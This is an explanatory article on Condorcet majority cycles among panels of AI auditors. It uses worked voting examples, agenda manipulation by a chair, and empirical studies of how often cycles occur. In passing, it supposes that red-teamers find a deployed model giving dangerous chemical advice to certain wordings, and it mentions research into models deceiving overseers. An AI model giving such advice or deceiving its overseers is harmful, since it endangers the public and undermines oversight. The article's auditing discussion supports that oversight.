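# Condorcet cycles among auditors of an AI system, and how to break them

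## What is a majority cycle, and what would AI auditors be voting on?

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, is a voting result in which most members of a group prefer option A to option B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This can happen even when each member's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described the effect in 1785. The Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull had discovered it five centuries earlier while studying church governance. Majority cycles are a topic in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences combine into one decision.

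The effect can trouble any small group that has to choose one course of action, and auditors of AI systems may become such a group. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the work as third-party checking of the most advanced AI developers' safety and security claims, using non-public information. They want each audit to end in a report with conclusions and recommendations. If several auditors examine the same model and recommend different things, a majority vote is the obvious way to reach a decision.

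### What auditors can rank

An audit covers only one model, so the auditors need something other than models to rank. During training, raters compare the model's outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Auditors of a finished model would most naturally rank the possible responses to a finding, meaning what the company should do about a fault that has come to light. They might also rank competing fixes for that fault, such as three designs for a filter, or rank hazards by urgency. Brundage and colleagues sort the hazards into misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, and a panel could easily split over which of these a company should tackle first.

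Suppose that red-teamers, people who attack a model on purpose to expose its faults, discover that a model already in public use will give dangerous chemical advice if the user words the request in a certain way. The company has four responses open to it:

- **A: filter dangerous requests.** A separate program screens what users type and blocks the risky part.
- **B: limit access to vetted users.** The model stays as it is, but only people whom the company has checked can use it.
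- **C: retrain the model** so that it stops giving the advice.
- **D: test further before acting.** The model stays in service while the auditors find out how serious the fault is.

A company could do two of these things, such as filtering this week and retraining over the next two months. "A now, C later" then counts as a fifth option, since the arithmetic only requires that the options be mutually exclusive.

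Auditors can honestly disagree about such a list. They may differ on facts, such as how quickly users will find a way around the filter, or on values, such as how much inconvenience to legitimate users a given cut in risk is worth. Halpern and colleagues make a similar distinction about raters. Standard training methods treat conflicting judgments as noisy readings of one underlying truth, which works where raters largely agree but fits badly where they want different things. Auditors may also disagree because they use different methods. Brundage and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems, and they want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and thresholds for success. Two competent auditors could therefore test the same model properly and reach different conclusions about it.

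### Three consistent auditors and a circular majority

Each auditor on the panel submits a ranking, a list of the options from best to worst, here without ties. The full set of rankings is the panel's profile. Because a ranking is a single ordered list, it is always transitive, which means that an auditor who places A over B and B over C also places A over C.

A pairwise majority is the result of taking two options and counting how many auditors rank each above the other. The margin is the winner's votes minus the loser's. If *n* auditors vote and *N*(X,Y) of them rank X above Y, then the margin of X over Y is

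*N*(X,Y) − *N*(Y,X) = 2*N*(X,Y) − *n*.

With an odd number of auditors, the margin cannot be zero, so every comparison has a winner. Three options require three comparisons, and four options require six.

The smallest cycle takes three auditors and three options, so we can set D aside for now. Auditor 1 ranks the options ABC because a filter can go live tomorrow, restricting access is the next quickest remedy, and retraining is slow and may introduce new faults. Auditor 2 ranks them BCA, believing that users will soon get around any filter, so the company should restrict access first and then retrain the model. Auditor 3 ranks them CAB. This auditor wants the fault removed from the model itself, would accept a filter as a stopgap, and sees restricted access as a heavy burden on the many users who have done nothing wrong.

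| Comparison | Auditor 1 (ABC) | Auditor 2 (BCA) | Auditor 3 (CAB) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2 to 1 |

The panel prefers filtering to restricting access, restricting access to retraining, and retraining to filtering, even though no auditor has made a mistake. Whatever the company does, two of the three auditors would both prefer another option. If it installs the filter, auditors 2 and 3 would prefer retraining, and if it retrains, auditors 1 and 2 would prefer restricted access.

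If a chair settles the matter by successive votes, the order of the votes determines the result, because the option held back for the last vote always wins. If the first vote is between A and B, the winner then loses to C. If it is between B and C, the winner loses to A, and if it is between A and C, the winner loses to B.

The panel's majority preferences are not transitive because a different pair of auditors forms each majority. Auditors 1 and 3 put A over B, while auditors 1 and 2 put B over C. Only auditor 1 holds both preferences, so only auditor 1 has to put A over C. The other two put C over A and outvote auditor 1.

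The same reasoning limits how large the majorities in a cycle can be, so cycles arise only when a panel is divided. If each auditor is asked whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether C is better than A, anyone with a transitive ranking can answer yes to at most two of the questions. A panel of *n* auditors therefore gives at most 2*n* yes answers, and the three majorities in a cycle average at most two-thirds of the panel. The example above reaches this limit. For a cycle of four options, the limit is three-quarters, because each auditor can agree with at most three of the four comparisons. If nine out of ten auditors prefer A to B and nine out of ten prefer B to C, at least eight must prefer A to C, so these three options cannot form a cycle.

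A majority cycle needs at least three options, because two options allow only one comparison. A single pass-or-fail vote on a model therefore cannot produce one.

If we bring back D, further testing, and all three auditors rank it last, the rankings become ABCD, BCAD and CABD. D loses to each of the others by 3 to 0, which makes it the Condorcet loser, the option that every other option beats. A still beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These three form the top cycle, also known as the Smith set, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. The panel has ruled out D, but it cannot choose among the other three by majority alone.

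Suppose instead that all three put D first: DABC, DBCA and DCAB. D now beats every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the top cycle is D alone. The circle among A, B and C is still there, but it no longer affects the decision. A panel needs a further procedure, called a cycle-breaking rule, only when the circle is at the top and no Condorcet winner exists.

### One auditor who contradicts their own judgments

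A single auditor can also produce a cycle. If a questionnaire asks about each pair of options separately instead of asking for a ranking, a tired auditor might choose A over B, B over C and C over A. These preferences are intransitive, and Condorcet held that such a vote would have to be discounted. It is more practical to ask the auditor to clarify, or to ask for rankings from the start, since a list from best to worst cannot contain a cycle.

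You cannot tell from the totals alone which kind of circle a panel has. Suppose one auditor ticks the contradictory answers above, a second ranks the options ABC, and a third ranks them CBA. The second and third disagree about every pair and cancel out, so the first auditor decides all three comparisons. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, just as with the three consistent auditors.

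The remedies differ, though. In the second panel, one auditor can reconsider, and the cycle disappears. In the first, there is nothing to correct, so asking the auditors to check their work will return the same three rankings. To tell which situation it is in, a panel has to keep each auditor's individual judgments. Much of the data on human judgments of AI doesn't include this detail. According to Halpern and colleagues, most of the alignment methods in their survey use only the share of people who prefer one answer to another, which can make a divided group look identical to a confused individual.

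### Who audits frontier models, and who settles their differences

Several kinds of outsiders examine frontier models in late 2026. Some are government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. In the United States, developers can voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems under a June 2026 order. The scheme gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

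Independent organisations do similar work by arrangement with the developers. METR, a non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people overseeing it. Staff from both contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which says the terms of such assessments are currently negotiated individually and strictly confidential. The public sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was.

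The newest auditors are those that AI developers have promised to hire. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process and receives all the reports. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post on 4 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and as Stan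 (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its drafters, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

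Rules for obtaining audit verdicts are much easier to find than rules for combining verdicts that conflict. Neither Mascellino's summary of the accord nor the Reuters story mentions a rule for combining them. The accord asks for only one external auditor, but the board committee will also hear from the internal auditors and the teams that run the controls. If all three rank filtering, restricted access and retraining as the auditors in the table did, two of them will prefer the same alternative to whichever option the committee chooses. The committee's own votes could also form a cycle if its members disagree and vote on the options pair by pair.

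Brundage and colleagues handle disagreement through hierarchy. They expect that one organisation will often lack the necessary range of expertise, so specialists in, say, biological weapons or information security work under a lead auditor, who is responsible for the scope, assessments, conclusions and report. This arrangement cannot produce a majority cycle because nobody votes. The specialists advise, and the lead auditor's ranking prevails. The drawback is that the lead auditor can overrule two specialists who agree with each other. For disputes between the auditor and the company, they recommend a structured escalation process, such as arbitration.

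The EU has an actual voting rule. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. The Commission says the panel's duties include alerting its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, to systemic risks. Article 18 of the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for a formal alert, so at least 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. Members vote yes or no on sending the alert, and a vote between two options cannot produce a cycle. The AI Office then decides whether to take any measures.

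A majority cycle could arise in the choice among measures. Once the AI Office has decided to act on an alert, the regulation provides for three panel members, a rapporteur and two contributors, to advise the Commission on adopting the measures. Three is the smallest number of people whose consistent rankings can form a majority cycle. The regulation sets no voting rule for these advisers, and Article 8 leaves further rules on voting to the panel's rules of procedure.

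## How does the four-option example work?

The fourth option, further testing, causes trouble when a panel splits almost evenly over it, but not when every auditor puts it last or every auditor puts it first. Darlington's *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (2018) gives an example with 605 voters and four candidates. Three candidates beat one another in a cycle by margins of about 200 votes, and the fourth loses to all three by a single vote.

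### Darlington's 605 voters

Darlington invented the numbers, and concedes that many voting theorists have little interest in such examples because a clever mathematician can construct one to support almost anything. Darlington therefore adds a story, in which four candidates are running for mayor of a village that must choose a site for a new park. A, B and C each back a different site, while D says the issue needs more study. If the three sites were equally popular and nothing else mattered, D would beat C, because the two-thirds of voters who favour A or B would prefer D to C. D would beat A and B for the same reason. But D also wants to expand the police force, which most voters oppose, and so loses every two-way race by one vote.

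| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| ABCD | 101 |
| DABC | 101 |
| BCAD | 101 |
| DBCA | 101 |
| CABD | 101 |
| DCAB | 100 |

A beats B by 403 votes to 202, a margin of 201. B beats C by 404 to 201, a margin of 203, and C beats A by 403 to 202, a margin of 201. Each of the three beats D by 303 to 302.

Two separate disagreements produce these totals. If we cross D out of every ranking, only three orders remain: ABC, BCA and CAB. They are the rankings of the three auditors who formed the smallest cycle, with about 200 voters in place of each auditor. The other disagreement is about D. Half of each group puts D first and the other half puts D last, so D gets the same 302 votes against every opponent. (For the story to fit the table, the police question has to matter more than the park to every voter, since nobody ranks D in the middle.)

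Darlington then counts how many voters would have to change their rankings to turn each candidate into a Condorcet winner. D needs one. If one voter moves D from last place to first, D wins all three comparisons by 303 to 302. A needs 101, because A loses to C by 201 votes and each changed vote reduces that margin by two. B also needs 101, and C needs 102. If we add a million voters to each of the six groups, A, B and C each need a million more changed votes, while D still needs one.

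### Eleven auditors with the same problem

Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010) has a much smaller example of the same kind, with 11 voters. Suppose they are auditors, and the options are again to filter dangerous requests (A), limit access to vetted users (B), retrain the model (C) or test further before acting (D). The rankings are Felsenthal's, but the auditing scenario is hypothetical.

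| Auditors | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | DACB |
| 3 | DBAC |
| 3 | CBAD |
| 1 | BACD |
| 2 | ACBD |

Leaving D aside, the panel has three camps. Four auditors rank the other options ACB. We can imagine that they put limiting access last to spare legitimate users. Another four rank them BAC, because they want the surest protection now and expect retraining to be slow. The remaining three rank them CBA, because they want the fault out of the model and do not trust filters.

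The auditors also disagree about D, further testing. Five rank it first because they think nobody can choose a remedy sensibly before learning how serious the fault is. The other six rank it last because they will not accept leaving the model in service during the tests.

| Comparison | Votes for each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A or C | A: 2 + 3 + 1 + 2; C: 3 | A wins 8 to 3 |
| C or B | C: 2 + 3 + 2; B: 3 + 1 | C wins 7 to 4 |
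| B or A | B: 3 + 3 + 1; A: 2 + 2 | B wins 7 to 4 |
| D or A | D: 2 + 3; A: 3 + 1 + 2 | A wins 6 to 5 |
| D or B | D: 2 + 3; B: 3 + 1 + 2 | B wins 6 to 5 |
| D or C | D: 2 + 3; C: 3 + 1 + 2 | C wins 6 to 5 |

The panel prefers filtering to retraining, retraining to limiting access, and limiting access to filtering. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to Darlington's, but that doesn't affect the argument. Further testing is the Condorcet loser, meaning that it loses to each of the other options, because six of the eleven auditors rank it last. If any one of those six moved it to the top, it would beat every other option by 6 to 5. Two auditors would have to change their rankings for filtering or limiting access to beat every other option, and three would have to for retraining.

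This combination takes at least four options. If there were only three, with no tied comparisons, and one lost to both of the others, the winner between those two would beat every other option. The panel would then have a Condorcet winner and no cycle to break. With four options, the three that beat D can form a cycle among themselves.

It also takes a fairly large panel. With an odd number of auditors, *n*, D must lose each comparison by at least one vote. For D to be strictly nearer to winning than the others, A, B and C must each lose their one comparison by at least three votes, so each majority in the circle needs at least (*n* + 3)/2 auditors. But the three majorities in a cycle add up to at most 2*n* votes. Therefore

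3(*n* + 3)/2 ≤ 2*n*, which gives *n* ≥ 9.

In a panel of three, five or seven auditors choosing among four options, the Condorcet loser can at best tie for nearest. A panel of nine is just large enough for it to be nearest without a tie. In the example, three auditors hold each of the three circular orders, and four of the nine put D first while five put it last.

### Should a panel ever choose what loses to everything?

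One plausible principle is that a panel should never choose an option that loses to every other. Further testing (D) is such an option, because six of the 11 auditors rank it last. Felsenthal calls it a "cardinal sin" for a voting procedure to elect an option that a majority ranks last, and would disqualify the procedure however rarely this happened. Darlington acknowledges another awkward fact about D. If all 11 auditors reversed their rankings, D would beat every other option by 6 to 5. A procedure that chooses D from the original rankings, and that always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one, would therefore choose D from the reversed rankings too.

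An equally plausible principle is that when no option beats all the others, the panel should choose the one that comes closest to doing so. Seven auditors prefer limiting access over filtering requests, seven prefer retraining the model over limiting access, and eight prefer filtering over retraining. When further testing is compared with any other option, only six auditors prefer the other option.

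Darlington turns this idea into a formal requirement. Suppose one option is already a Condorcet winner, or would become one if a single voter moved it to the top, while every other option would need at least *k* changed votes. A voting system fails the requirement if it rejects that option no matter how large *k* is. In the 605-voter example, the requirement selects D.

No procedure can satisfy both principles in this example. Felsenthal would rule D out, while Darlington would choose it, arguing from how close the options are to the voters in a spatial model. The standard cycle-breaking rules also disagree about D.

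The two principles conflict less sharply in the smaller panel. D needs one changed ranking where A and B need two, so a second auditor with doubts about D could erase its lead. The lead also depends on what counts as a change. If we count each move up past one neighbour, A and B need two moves each and D needs three, because it has to pass three options. In Darlington's table, D still needs three moves but A, B and C need at least 101 each, so D leads by either measure.

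A third measure of nearness reverses the result in both examples. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, scores each option by how many others it beats and treats the highest scorer as the closest thing to a Condorcet winner. A, B and C each beat two options and D beats none, so D gets the lowest possible score on this measure, which ignores how narrow the defeats were.

An option that loses every comparison by one vote may still need more than one changed ranking to win. In another of Miller's examples, relabelled here, three voters rank the options ABDC, BCDA and CADB. D loses every comparison by 2 to 1, although nobody ranks it last. A different pair of voters defeats D each time, so no single voter can reverse all three results. D needs two changed rankings to win, while A, B and C need one each. In the 11-auditor panel, one changed ranking is enough for D because the same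 six auditors defeat it every time, and any one of them can reverse all three results. A Condorcet loser that sharply divides a panel can therefore be closer to winning than one that everybody finds mediocre.

### A cycle that includes all four options

In these examples, the circle has three members and D lies outside it. A cycle can also include all four options, in which case there is no Condorcet loser. To get one, we can take one auditor from each of the three camps and split retraining into two versions. The auditors are again hypothetical, and lower-case letters keep their options apart from the earlier list:

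- **x:** retrain the model and retest it before putting it back into service.
- **y:** retrain the model and put it back without a retest.
- **a:** filter dangerous requests.
- **b:** limit access to vetted users.

The three auditors rank the options, from best to worst, as xyba, axyb and baxy. All three prefer x to y. The other majorities are all 2 to 1, with x and y each beating b, b beating a, and a beating both x and y. The majorities therefore form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats b, b beats a, and a beats x.

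Suppose the chair puts two options to the vote at a time and drops the loser. In the first vote, a beats x. Then b beats a, and finally y beats b. The panel has decided to retrain the model without a retest, even though every member would rather have the retest.

A series of knockout votes among four options uses only three of the six possible comparisons. In this meeting, the panel never compared x with y, the one pair on which it was unanimous. The minutes would show that y beat b, b beat a and a beat x, which looks like a simple ranking with y at the top and x at the bottom.

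Fishburn (1974) examined this effect and four other paradoxes in *Paradoxes of Voting*. Brams and Fishburn later called it the dominated candidate paradox and illustrated it with 13 voters. Miller explains why it can't happen with fewer than four options. Since everyone prefers x to y, anyone who prefers y to another option also prefers x to that option, so x beats every option that y beats. For y to win, another option must first eliminate x, and an option that y beats must then eliminate that one. Here, a eliminates x, and b eliminates a.

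The result is unusual even for these three auditors. Four options can come up in 12 different orders, if swapping the first two doesn't count as a new order. Sincere voting leads to a in five of them, x in three, b in three and y in only one. Fishburn's simulations with randomly generated rankings also suggested that the more extreme forms of the paradoxes are exceedingly unlikely in practice. This is somewhat reassuring if the order is accidental, but less so if someone who knows the rankings chose it.

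### Whoever sets the order can set the result

A chair who knows how the three auditors rank the options can obtain any of the four:

| Order of votes | Winner of first vote | Winner of second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against a, then b, then y | a | b | y |
| x against y, then a, then b | x | a | b |
| y against b, then x, then a | y | x | a |
| a against b, then y, then x | b | y | x |

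The chair of the 11-auditor panel has a little less freedom, because further testing loses to every other option and so can never win. Successive votes never select such an option, which is called a Condorcet loser. The chair can again secure any one of the other three options by holding it back until after the vote between the other two. Each of the three wins in four of the 12 possible orders.

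Larger panels can also end up with an option that everyone ranks below another. In a different example from Felsenthal, again with 11 voters, three rank the options abcd from best to worst, two cabd, one cdab and five dabc. All 11 prefer a to b. If d first meets a, the winner meets c and that winner meets b, then d beats a by 6 to 5, c beats d by 6 to 5, and b beats c by 8 to 3, so b wins. With the same rankings but a different order of votes, d can win instead. If a first meets b, the winner meets c and that winner meets d, then a beats b by 11 to 0 and c by 8 to 3 but loses to d by 6 to 5.

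Auditors who anticipate the later votes may avoid the worst outcomes. In the order of votes that leads to y, the auditor who ranks the options baxy helps b, their first choice, win the second vote, but b then loses to y, their last choice. If this auditor had voted for a instead, a would have reached the final vote and beaten y by 2 to 1. Such foresight also prevents the dominated option from winning in Brams and Fishburn's 13-voter example.

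The chair still has power when the auditors look ahead. In the smallest cycle, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, suppose the chair holds C back for the last vote. C wins if the auditors vote sincerely. If they look ahead, they see that A would lose to C in the last vote and B would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Auditors 1 and 2 prefer B, so B wins. A chair who expects the auditors to look ahead can choose the order accordingly.

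Parliaments often vote this way on competing versions of a bill. Darlington considers the method clearly unsuitable for ordinary elections, partly because the order of the votes may be arbitrary or insiders may manipulate it. An audit panel has the same reasons for caution, and a small panel may be especially easy to manipulate because its chair will often have heard everyone's opinion before the first vote. Drawing the order by lot would stop the chair from steering the outcome, but the outcome would still depend on the order drawn.

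Collecting full rankings and counting every pair is safer, and the counting takes no more of the auditors' time once they have ranked the options. If a panel has to vote in steps, it can at least compare the final winner with each option it dropped. The three auditors would then compare y with x and reject y unanimously. They would still have to deal with the cycle, because x loses to a.

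## How often do cycles occur in real votes, and what did Tideman and Plassmann find?

Darlington and Felsenthal invented their voters, but real electorates occasionally produce cycles too. In the 2021 Minneapolis City Council election for Ward 2, more voters preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon than the reverse, more preferred Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and more preferred Wonsley to Arab. A 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, also produced a cycle, in which one of the three majorities was only 11,370 to 11,322.

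Cycles are hard to count because voters in most elections mark only one name, so the rest of their ranking is unknown. Researchers therefore rely on the few elections with ranked ballots, or on surveys in which people score several politicians, since the scores imply a ranking. The economists Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann used both kinds of data.

### Six contests out of 883

Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, used ranked ballots from 84 elections, obtained from the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation that promotes ranked voting. They extracted 883 three-candidate contests by taking three candidates at a time and ignoring the rest. The contests had between 350 and 1,957 voters, with an average of about 716. Tideman and Plassmann found a cycle rate of 0.7%.

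Their second set came from the American National Election Studies surveys from 1970 to 2004. Respondents rated politicians on a "thermometer" scale, and a higher rating counted as a preference. These contests had between 759 and 2,521 "voters", and the cycle rate was 0.4%.

The British figure is six contests out of 883, or 0.68% before rounding, and some of the six may not be true cycles. Tideman and Plassmann define a voting cycle as an outcome in which no candidate beats all the others, which includes ties for first place. The share of true cycles can therefore be lower than 0.7%, but not higher.

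### Why the spatial model fitted best

Six cases are too few to show how the rate depends on the number of voters, so Tideman and Plassmann compared 12 statistical models to find one that generates elections like the real ones. An election with three candidates has six possible rankings, and each model generates the number of voters who hold each ranking in a different way.

The simplest model is impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With 1,000 voters, about 95% of two-way contests would end with a margin of 62 votes or less, but real elections often have clear favourites. A variant called impartial anonymous culture allows lopsided results, because it treats every possible division of the voters among the six rankings as equally likely. But any of the rankings can be the popular ones, with no connection between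 them.

The spatial model represents the three candidates as points on a plane and the voters as a round cloud of points, dense in the middle and thin at the edges. Each voter prefers the nearer candidate. For any two candidates, a straight line halfway between them separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The three lines meet at one point and divide the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking. Going around that point, the sectors are ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA and BAC, so neighbouring rankings differ by a single swap.

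A plausible reason for the good fit is that real opinion clusters in the same way. When many voters rank the candidates ABC, a fair number usually hold the neighbouring rankings ACB or BAC, and fewer hold the opposite, CBA.

This geometry makes cycles unlikely. A cycle from A to B to C and back to A depends on voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which occupy alternate sectors around the point. A single cloud with one dense centre does not favour alternate sectors. More than half of the cloud lies on the same side of the line between A and B as its centre, so the candidate nearer the centre wins that comparison. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the whole cloud ranks the candidates by their distance from the centre, and no cycle can form. A cycle can appear only if the voters who turn out are, by chance, an unrepresentative sample of the cloud, and this happens less often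 as the number of voters grows.

*Three Empirical Analyses of Voting* (Song 2022), a dissertation that Tideman supervised, reports that Tideman and Plassmann simulated a million elections for each model and electorate size. With 1,000 voters, the cycle rate was 12.45% under impartial culture, 6.55% under impartial anonymous culture and 0.53% under the spatial model. Only the spatial model's rate is close to the rates in the real ballots and surveys.

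A good fit doesn't mean that voters really measure distances. Plassmann and Tideman (2014) later used a version of the spatial model to compare voting rules in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* They say they chose it solely because it reproduces the pattern of observed ballots, and they note that other researchers have tested it as an account of voters' behaviour and rejected it. Plassmann and Tideman had calibrated the model only for three candidates. Four candidates allow 24 rankings, which take at least three dimensions to represent, and Song has since extended the model to that case.

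### Many of the simulated cycles are ties

The cycle rates usually quoted for the spatial model are 5% with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. They appear to be too high, because an even number of voters can tie.

Under impartial culture, the true cycle rate in a very large electorate is about 8.8%, but the simulations with 1,000 voters gave 12.45%. Ties explain the difference, because with 1,000 voters any given pair of candidates ties about 2.5% of the time, and a tie can leave the election without an outright winner even when there is no cycle.

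The 2014 paper allows a cleaner count of cycles. In each simulated election, Plassmann and Tideman checked whether removing a losing candidate would change the winner. If the number of voters is odd and the voting rule always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, the winner changes exactly when there is a cycle. A Condorcet winner still wins after a loser drops out. In a cycle, the winner loses head-to-head to one of the other two candidates, and that candidate wins if the third is removed.

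On this measure, the rate was 3.06% with 100 voters and 0.48% with 101. Ties probably explain the gap, since they are impossible with 101 voters, and one extra voter could hardly make cycles themselves six times rarer.

| Voters | No outright winner (2012 simulations) | Cycles with one voter more (2014 simulations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.48% |
| 1,000 | 0.53% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.09% |

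At 100 voters, roughly nine-tenths of the reported cycles are probably ties. The comparison is not exact because Tideman and Plassmann changed their model between the two estimates. That change also explains why the later figure is higher in the bottom row. They had found that real ballots vary more from election to election than they would if voters decided independently, so they added variation that does not fade as the electorate grows. With more voters, the cycle rate falls towards zero in the earlier version but levels off at about 0.085%, or one election in 1,200, in the newer one.

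### Triples from one election are not independent

The 883 British contests come from only 84 elections, more than ten from each on average. An election with *n* candidates contains

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6

different triples, so five candidates give 10 triples and ten candidates give 120. A few crowded elections can supply most of the data.

The triples from one election also share the same voters, and they overlap. With ten candidates, the result between any two appears in eight triples. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and a fourth candidate, D, is so similar to A that every voter ranks the two side by side. Then D also forms a cycle with B and C, and a single disagreement among the voters counts twice.

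If the 883 contests were independent, six cases would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.25% and 1.5%. They are not independent, so the real uncertainty is wider. We also can't calculate a rate per election without knowing how many elections the six cases came from. The share of the 84 elections affected could be anywhere from about 1%, if all six cases came from one election, to 7%, if each came from a different one.

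### Why other counts differ

Other researchers have reported rates from almost zero to 17%. Song formed every possible triple of politicians from 1,022 surveys in the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German poll in which respondents score politicians from −5 to 5. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates after 253 national elections in 59 countries. In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen pooled 37 published studies of real votes, large and small. In 2024, Andrew Myers examined 10,354 non-political polls from the free online voting service he runs.

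| Count | Contests | Voters in each | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Plassmann, British ballots | 883 triples | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| Tideman and Plassmann, American surveys | triples | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |
| Song, German surveys | 181,579 triples | 179 to 3,345 | 0.11% (206 triples) |
| Barbaro and Kurella, national surveys | 253 elections | about 1,730 on average | 0.4% (one election, not robust) |
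| Van Deemen, published cases | 265 elections | varied | 9.4% (25 elections) |
| Myers, online polls | polls | at least 10 | 17% |
| Myers, online polls | polls | at least 100 | 2.1% |
| Myers, online polls | polls | at least 300 | 1.2% |

Van Deemen's figure is high partly because scholars often study votes that looked odd and seldom study those with an obvious winner. The political scientist William Riker, for instance, reconstructed the preferences behind the US House of Representatives' 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico, and found a cycle. If cycles occurred in 1% of votes, and researchers were ten times as likely to publish a vote with a cycle as one without, about 9% of the published cases would contain a cycle. Nobody knows the size of this bias, and the review also includes small bodies, where cycles may actually be more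 common.

Myers did not choose polls for their interesting results, so that kind of selection bias cannot explain the 17%. The number of voters makes a large difference. The 17% covers all polls with at least 10 votes, including the larger ones, where cycles were less common, so the rate among polls with 10 to 99 votes must be even higher. Some of those small polls may have ended in ties. The number of options also matters, because each added option creates new triples that could form a cycle.

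The measured rate of cycles also depends on whether researchers count triples or whole elections. A cycle among three candidates is harmless if a fourth beats all of them, as the option of further testing did when every auditor on the panel ranked it first. *What difference does a voting rule make?* (Song 2023) found a Condorcet winner in 1,021 of the 1,022 German surveys, even though the surveys contained 206 cyclic triples, including cycles with a tied comparison. Similarly, five of the 8,099 triples in Barbaro and Kurella's data were cyclic, but in four of those five, all three candidates lost to a Condorcet winner. The rate per election matters more to a panel that has to choose only one course of action.

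Cycle rates are also low in studies of ranked American elections. Song found a Condorcet winner in each of 115 local elections. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune found only the Minneapolis cycle in a different set of 189 elections held between 2004 and 2022.

Only one election in Barbaro and Kurella's data, Peru's 2011 presidential election, had no Condorcet winner. To see whether the cycle could be due to chance in who answered the survey, they drew 10,000 new samples at random from the respondents, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed. About three-quarters of the new samples had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was usually the Condorcet winner. They conclude that none of the 253 elections offers robust evidence of a cycle.

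One weak point in the researchers' method is that they placed a party last when a respondent had not rated it. When they used the party's median rating instead, cycles were just as rare. They also added small random amounts to every rating to break ties between parties, and in most elections none of 10,000 attempts produced a cycle.

### What keeps cycles rare in these electorates

A simple explanation from the German surveys is that majorities almost never preferred the politician with the lower median score. A politician's median is the middle score when all the respondents' scores are put in order. Song compared the medians with the majority results for 55,321 pairs of politicians. The medians differed in 41,512 pairs, and the politician with the lower median won the majority in only 213 of those. In all 213, the medians were at most one point apart.

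In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at least one winner must have a median no higher than the loser's, because the three medians cannot each be higher than the next all the way around. Such a win is possible only between politicians of nearly equal standing, and even then a cycle occurs only if the other two majorities complete it.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the regularity to ideology. In their data, people rate a party lower the further they think it is from their own position on a left-right scale. If this rule held perfectly, the rankings would be single-peaked, meaning that all the options fit on one shared line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point. Single-peaked rankings cannot produce a majority cycle among an odd number of voters. Real voters don't follow the rule perfectly, and in about half of the elections, three dimensions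 were needed to describe the ratings adequately. But a rough tendency is enough to prevent most cycles, provided that few voters rank the middle option last.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows how much protection this gives even in a close race. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks, which made it the Condorcet winner. To create a cycle, GroenLinks would have to overtake the VVD while the VVD overtook D66. Only one strict ranking helps with both: GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Few people want a green party most and the centre least, and only 50 respondents held that ranking. Barbaro and Kurella calculate that it would take 16 additional voters, all with this ranking, to create the cycle, and a random sample of new voters would almost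 never look like that.

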